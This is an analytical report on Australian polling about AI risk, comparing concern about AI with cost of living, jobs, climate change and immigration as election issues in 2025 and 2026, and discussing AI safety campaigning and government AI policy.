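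The time limit probably explains some of the gap too, since the Minderoo Foundation's statement had none, but its effect may be small. About a third of SARA's respondents thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, not many more than the quarter who saw a risk within 20 years. But "moderately likely" is a stronger claim than "a risk", so this comparison would understate the effect of a longer period.

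Misuse worries more people than loss of control. The clearest evidence is the Safe AI Campaign's January survey, in which the same people rated both on the same scale. Criminal misuse concerned 84 per cent of respondents, AI weapons 77 per cent and conscious, uncontrollable AI 68 per cent. The gap almost disappears when people name the biggest risk in their own words: 11 per cent name criminal misuse and 10 per cent name loss of control.

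Offering a middle answer greatly changes the results of questions about AI's risks and benefits. In an ANU survey, 45.4 per cent were equally excited and concerned about AI, 34.4 per cent were more concerned and about 20 per cent were more excited, according to ANU Reporter's *Australians sceptical when it comes to future of AI*. If the people in the middle had split in the same proportions as everyone else, 63 per cent would have been more concerned, almost exactly Lowy's figure. Reporting only that a third of Australians are mainly concerned would therefore make them sound too relaxed about AI.

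The same adjustment raises the Safe AI Campaign's figure from 46 to 58 per cent, closing 12 points of its 18-point gap with Lowy. Sampling error is too small to explain the other 6 points. They could remain because unsure people lean towards the risks more than others do, or because the two polls recruited people differently.

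## How AI ranks against cost of living and other election issues

Around the May 2025 federal election, several pollsters asked Australians to choose between issues, and more did so in 2026. The cost of living dominated the results. AI rarely appears in them, often because pollsters did not offer it as an answer, as in the Australian Election Study.

### What voters named in 2025

After the election, 2,070 voters completed the Australian Election Study's questionnaire, online or on paper. They chose which of ten issues had been most important "to you and your family" during the campaign. Cameron and colleagues report that health came second, with 13 per cent, behind the cost of living. Economic management (12), taxation (10) and housing affordability (8) followed, while climate change got 5 per cent and national security 3. The wording favours household matters, so a voter who worries mostly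 about the state of the world might still have chosen the cost of living. AI was not on the list, but the wording would have put it at a disadvantage too.

In an ANU survey of more than 3,600 people during the campaign, 74.6 per cent rated the cost of living as the top priority, about twice the Australian Election Study's figure. The gap suggests that ANU's respondents rated each issue separately, which makes the result closer to a measure of concern. ANU's summary gives no figure for AI.

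The largest exercise was Vote Compass, an online tool from the public broadcaster, the ABC, that compares users' views with the parties' positions. More than 250,000 people used it. According to the Australia Institute (2025), a think tank that campaigns on climate, about 12 per cent ranked climate change as their top concern, ahead of housing, health and immigration. In the Australian Election Study, the share for climate change was less than half that, and it ranked below all three. Vote Compass's margin of error is only 0.2 points, but people choose to use it, and those who do are probably more interested in politics than most. A tool like this might also overstate concern about AI, since the people most worried about it are the most likely to look for a place to say so.

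### Issue lists without AI

Each month the polling company Ipsos asks about 1,000 adults to choose the three most important issues facing the country from a list of 19. In June, 62 per cent chose the cost of living, 42 per cent housing and 26 per cent the economy (Ipsos, 2026). The list includes drug abuse, personal debt and petrol prices, but not AI. Ipsos has results for all 19 issues going back to 2010, so the series is useful for tracking them over time, but it can't detect concern about an issue that isn't on the list.

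Voters can be much more likely to choose an issue when a poll lists it. RedBridge Group's *EnergyShift* (2026), a poll for the gas pipeline industry, asked 2,009 voters in July to pick the most important issue for the federal government from a list of ten or write in another. Migration was on the list for the first time, and 14 per cent of voters chose it, as did 34 per cent of supporters of One Nation, a right-wing party that campaigns against immigration. In March, when migration was not listed, only 8 per cent of voters had written in any issue. Opinion had probably not changed much in between, because Ipsos recorded 24 per cent for immigration in both March and June. Many voters who cared about migration had apparently chosen a listed issue instead.

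AI could be in the same position, but it starts from a lower base. In July, at most 3 per cent of voters wrote in AI, since all write-in answers together made up 3 per cent.

Open-ended questions avoid the problem. In February, 1,000 adults named up to three issues in their own words for JWS Research's *True Issues 40* (2026). Twelve issues drew at least 6 per cent each, led by the cost of living at 56 per cent, and AI was not among them. The question picks up new worries quickly. After war closed the Strait of Hormuz and disrupted oil supplies, the next survey, JWS Research's *True Issues 41* (2026), had a new category for fuel in May, at 9 per cent. If AI had been on many people's minds, it should have shown up too.

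JWS also gave its February respondents a list of 25 issues and asked them to choose five. The closest option to AI was "innovation, science and technology", which 6 per cent chose, compared with an average of 20 per cent across the list. People afraid of AI might not choose this option because it sounds like a request for more AI.

In July 2026, Essential Research asked 1,060 people to rank their top three of ten issues, including "managing technology change and AI". Its methodology document gives the question but not the results. Because each person chose three of the ten, the average score across the options would be 30 per cent, so a score of 20 per cent for AI might look high but would be below average. The list also left out housing, usually one of the strongest issues competing with AI. AI may be a recent addition, because it is not among the topics listed with Essential Research's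 *Most important issues for the new government to act on* (2025), from the week after the election.

| Poll | Date | Task | Could people choose AI? | Cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Election Study (Cameron and colleagues) | After the May 2025 election | Choose one of 10 | No | 36% |
| ANU | 2025 campaign | Rate priorities | Not stated | 74.6% |
| JWS Research | February 2026 | Name up to three, no list | Yes, unprompted | 56% |
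| JWS Research | February 2026 | Choose five of 25 | No | 77% |
| Ipsos | June 2026 | Choose three of 19 | No | 62% |
| RedBridge Group | July 2026 | Choose one of 10 or write in another | Only by writing it in | 59% |
| Essential Research | July 2026 | Rank three of 10 | Yes, with "technology change" | Not given with the questions |

None of these questions asks whether a party's AI policy would change a person's vote, which would be a more direct test. A voter could leave AI out of her top three issues and still use it to decide between two parties she liked equally.

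### AI in the 2025 campaign

*Aussies prompt politicians for real action on AI rules*, a report by Dudley-Nicholson for the newswire AAP, found that neither major party had addressed AI regulation during the campaign. It cited a survey of more than 1,000 adults in which 69 per cent called regulating AI extremely or very important. Harry Godber of the Tech Council of Australia, an industry group, told AAP that technology policy had not been "front and centre".

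Australians for AI Safety, which the charity Good Ancestors coordinates, tried to make AI an election issue by asking the parties about two policies. One was an AI Safety Institute, an independent body that would test advanced models and advise the government. The other was an AI Act that would place mandatory safeguards and legal liability on companies that build or use high-risk AI.

Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced the results. The Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia, mining magnate Clive Palmer's Trumpet of Patriots, Senator David Pocock and other independents fully backed both policies. The Libertarian Party generally opposed them as "government schemes". Labor and the Coalition each got a question mark. The Coalition accused Labor of failing to act on AI but took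 no clear position on either policy.

The scorecard came out on 30 April, three days before polling day and after early voting had opened, so few people can have seen it before they voted. It also shows only what parties were willing to endorse when asked, which is much less than campaigning on those positions. The major parties barely differed on AI, and even on housing affordability, where both had detailed plans, a third of voters in the Australian Election Study saw no difference between them.

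Accounts of the 2026 state elections also focus on subjects other than AI. *Political and policy attitudes in an age of pessimism, March 2026* (Biddle and Gray, 2026) focuses its account of the South Australian election on the rise of One Nation, which won four lower house seats. ANU reports that people in focus groups before the Coalition's landslide in Victoria in November talked about corruption, potholes and a sense of social decay. These accounts are too brief to rule out a minor role for AI, and state governments have less say over AI than the federal government does.

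### An American poll that measured both

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a United States poll of 3,008 registered voters on both extinction risk from AI and the issues that mattered most to them. In the poll, conducted between 29 May and 3 June, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, while 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. Exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

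By subtraction, only about 2 per cent of the sample both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. That is roughly 7 per cent of the people who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else (4 of the remaining 73 percentage points). These figures are approximate because of rounding, but people who expected AI to end humanity were apparently hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue. About two-thirds of those who prioritised AI did not think extinction likely, so they must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

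"Don't care" in the title overstates the data, because a voter might care about AI but rank it third, or think that no politician can do anything about it.

The result may not carry over to Australia. The largest AI companies are American, so American voters probably hear more about them, and because voting there is voluntary, those who turn out tend to follow politics more closely. Both differences suggest that an Australian figure for salience would be lower than 6 per cent. However, Xinhua cites a Pew Research Center survey of more than 30 countries in which Australians were among the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. The American poll also came before the warnings of September 2026. Australian pollsters could settle the matter cheaply by asking both questions in one survey.

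### Can concern become votes?

Campaigners believe a party could win votes by taking up AI safety. Greg Sadler, spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety, argued that people who want leaders with a vision for the future need to "vote with future-focused issues like AI in mind". Taylor Hawkins of Foundations for Tomorrow, another advocacy group, said Australians were tired of politicians putting off hard decisions. The campaigners can point to a scorecard on which the Greens and Clive Palmer's party agreed, and to polls that have repeatedly found majority support for regulation, including The Guardian's *Guardian Essential poll* (2025).

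Sceptics reply that people readily express worry about AI when a pollster raises the subject, but have to pay their bills whether or not anyone asks about them. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs made a similar argument about American voters, saying that the danger "stays theoretical" as long as people don't see AI affecting their own lives.

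Climate change is a useful comparison for AI risk because it is also a large, long-term danger, and it has had decades of campaigning and a party devoted to it. Between the 2022 and 2025 elections, the share of voters who named it as their top issue fell from 10 to 5 per cent. Cameron and colleagues attribute the fall largely to the cost of living. Among Greens voters, 27 per cent named an environmental issue, down from at least half at earlier elections. Botha and Payne, in *Less about climate change, more on reducing migration*, found a similar shift in a separate survey of thousands of people.

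Concern about the environment fell much less. Biddle and Gray found in March 2026 that the most common view was still that Australia does too little for the environment, though fewer people held it than during the pandemic. So having a party to champion an issue does not protect it when household budgets tighten. This is bad news for campaigners on AI risk, because they have no movement or party like those climate change had.

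Part of the fall in the share of voters choosing climate change may come from a change in the list of issues. The Australian Election Study offered housing affordability for the first time in 2025, and 8 per cent of voters chose it, rising to 14 per cent among those under 30. Some of them might otherwise have chosen climate change. Other voters may have felt that the Labor government elected in 2022 was already dealing with the problem.

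Money worries do not always push other issues aside. In Ipsos's annual figures, the share of Australians who chose unemployment rose from 16 to 35 per cent between 2019 and 2020, and the share who chose the economy rose from 24 to 45 per cent. The share who chose the environment stayed at 25 per cent. That period included the Black Summer bushfires, whose smoke covered Sydney and Melbourne. Even during a recession, people kept a long-term danger near the top of their list when they could see its effects.

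Immigration is the campaigners' best precedent. It rose from 7 per cent in Ipsos's polling in 2023 to 24 per cent in June 2026, while the cost of living stayed at around 60 per cent. Over the same period One Nation grew from a fringe party to one with 21.5 per cent of the national vote, according to Roy Morgan's *Federal Vote* (2026). Biddle and Gray found that support for stricter border control was one of the policy views that most distinguished people who rate the party highly. An issue can therefore become more prominent, and apparently help a party gain votes, while most people still put household costs first. But One Nation had campaigned on immigration for almost thirty years, and its supporters connect immigration to rents and crowded hospitals.

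The same Roy Morgan poll suggests that small groups of voters may soon matter more than they did in 2025. In late November 2026 the Coalition had 26.5 per cent support, Labor 23.5, One Nation 21.5 and the Greens 15.5. When parties are that close, a shift of two or three points in a seat can decide which candidates reach the final two.

AI is most likely to influence votes through people's concerns about their jobs. ANU's *Most Australians believe life was better 50 years ago* (2026) reports that in a March survey of 3,662 adults, 30.3 per cent of employed people were concerned that machines or computer programs would replace their jobs, nearly double the share in 2018. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job at 26.8 per cent, when unemployment was 4.3 per cent. Xinhua reports that 76 per cent of Australians told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.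 In the Safe AI Campaign's January survey, 83 per cent of respondents rated the future of employment as important, while AI itself ranked eighth of ten technology issues, at 68 per cent.

So far this fear has not made jobs a leading issue. Only 9 per cent chose unemployment in the June Ipsos survey, and 1 per cent chose jobs in RedBridge's. Many people chose unemployment in Ipsos's polling in 2020, when people were losing work, but the share was back to 10 per cent by 2022. If AI causes large layoffs, it could rise as quickly again. The share choosing petrol prices rose from 7 to 32 per cent between February and April 2026, then fell back to 15 per cent by June.

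People who voted on AI's threat to jobs would not necessarily be voting on catastrophic risk. A bookkeeper replaced by software would probably want income support, retraining or limits on automation, none of which would make it harder for someone to build a biological weapon with AI. The same applies to power prices, which were among the options when Essential Research asked in July 2026 what would worry people about a data centre in their area. A cheaper tariff could fully satisfy a voter angry about her bill. Anger about jobs or bills might still help people campaigning on catastrophic risk indirectly, by making politicians willing to regulate AI companies at all.

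### Policy without salience

Governments also act on issues that few people base their vote on. In January 2024, the Labor government said in an interim response to a public consultation that it would consider mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. It proposed a set that September, and consultation closed in October. A Senate inquiry made 13 recommendations on AI in November, but Dudley-Nicholson reported that the government went into the election without introducing mandatory restrictions. It had also not yet created the AI Safety Institute it had committed to.

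The re-elected government announced the institute in late 2025, about six months after a campaign in which it had barely mentioned AI. It then released a National AI Plan that relied mainly on existing laws instead of the guardrails it had proposed. Voters are very unlikely to have forced either decision. In January 2026 only 9 per cent of Australians had heard of the institute or the plan, according to Calabrese, though most thought they could be effective once given basic information about them.

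The two outcomes suggest that salience with voters matters more when business opposes a policy. An institute costs the government little and imposes few obligations on business, so advice from officials and researchers, and the example of other countries, may be enough to get one built. Mandatory guardrails put costs on companies, which have the means and motive to oppose them, and the Productivity Commission sided with the companies. A minister who overrules such opponents usually wants voters' support in return. Two decisions by one government are weak evidence, and ministers may have found the economic case against new rules convincing. But when nine in ten people have not heard of a policy, strengthening or dropping it changes few votes.
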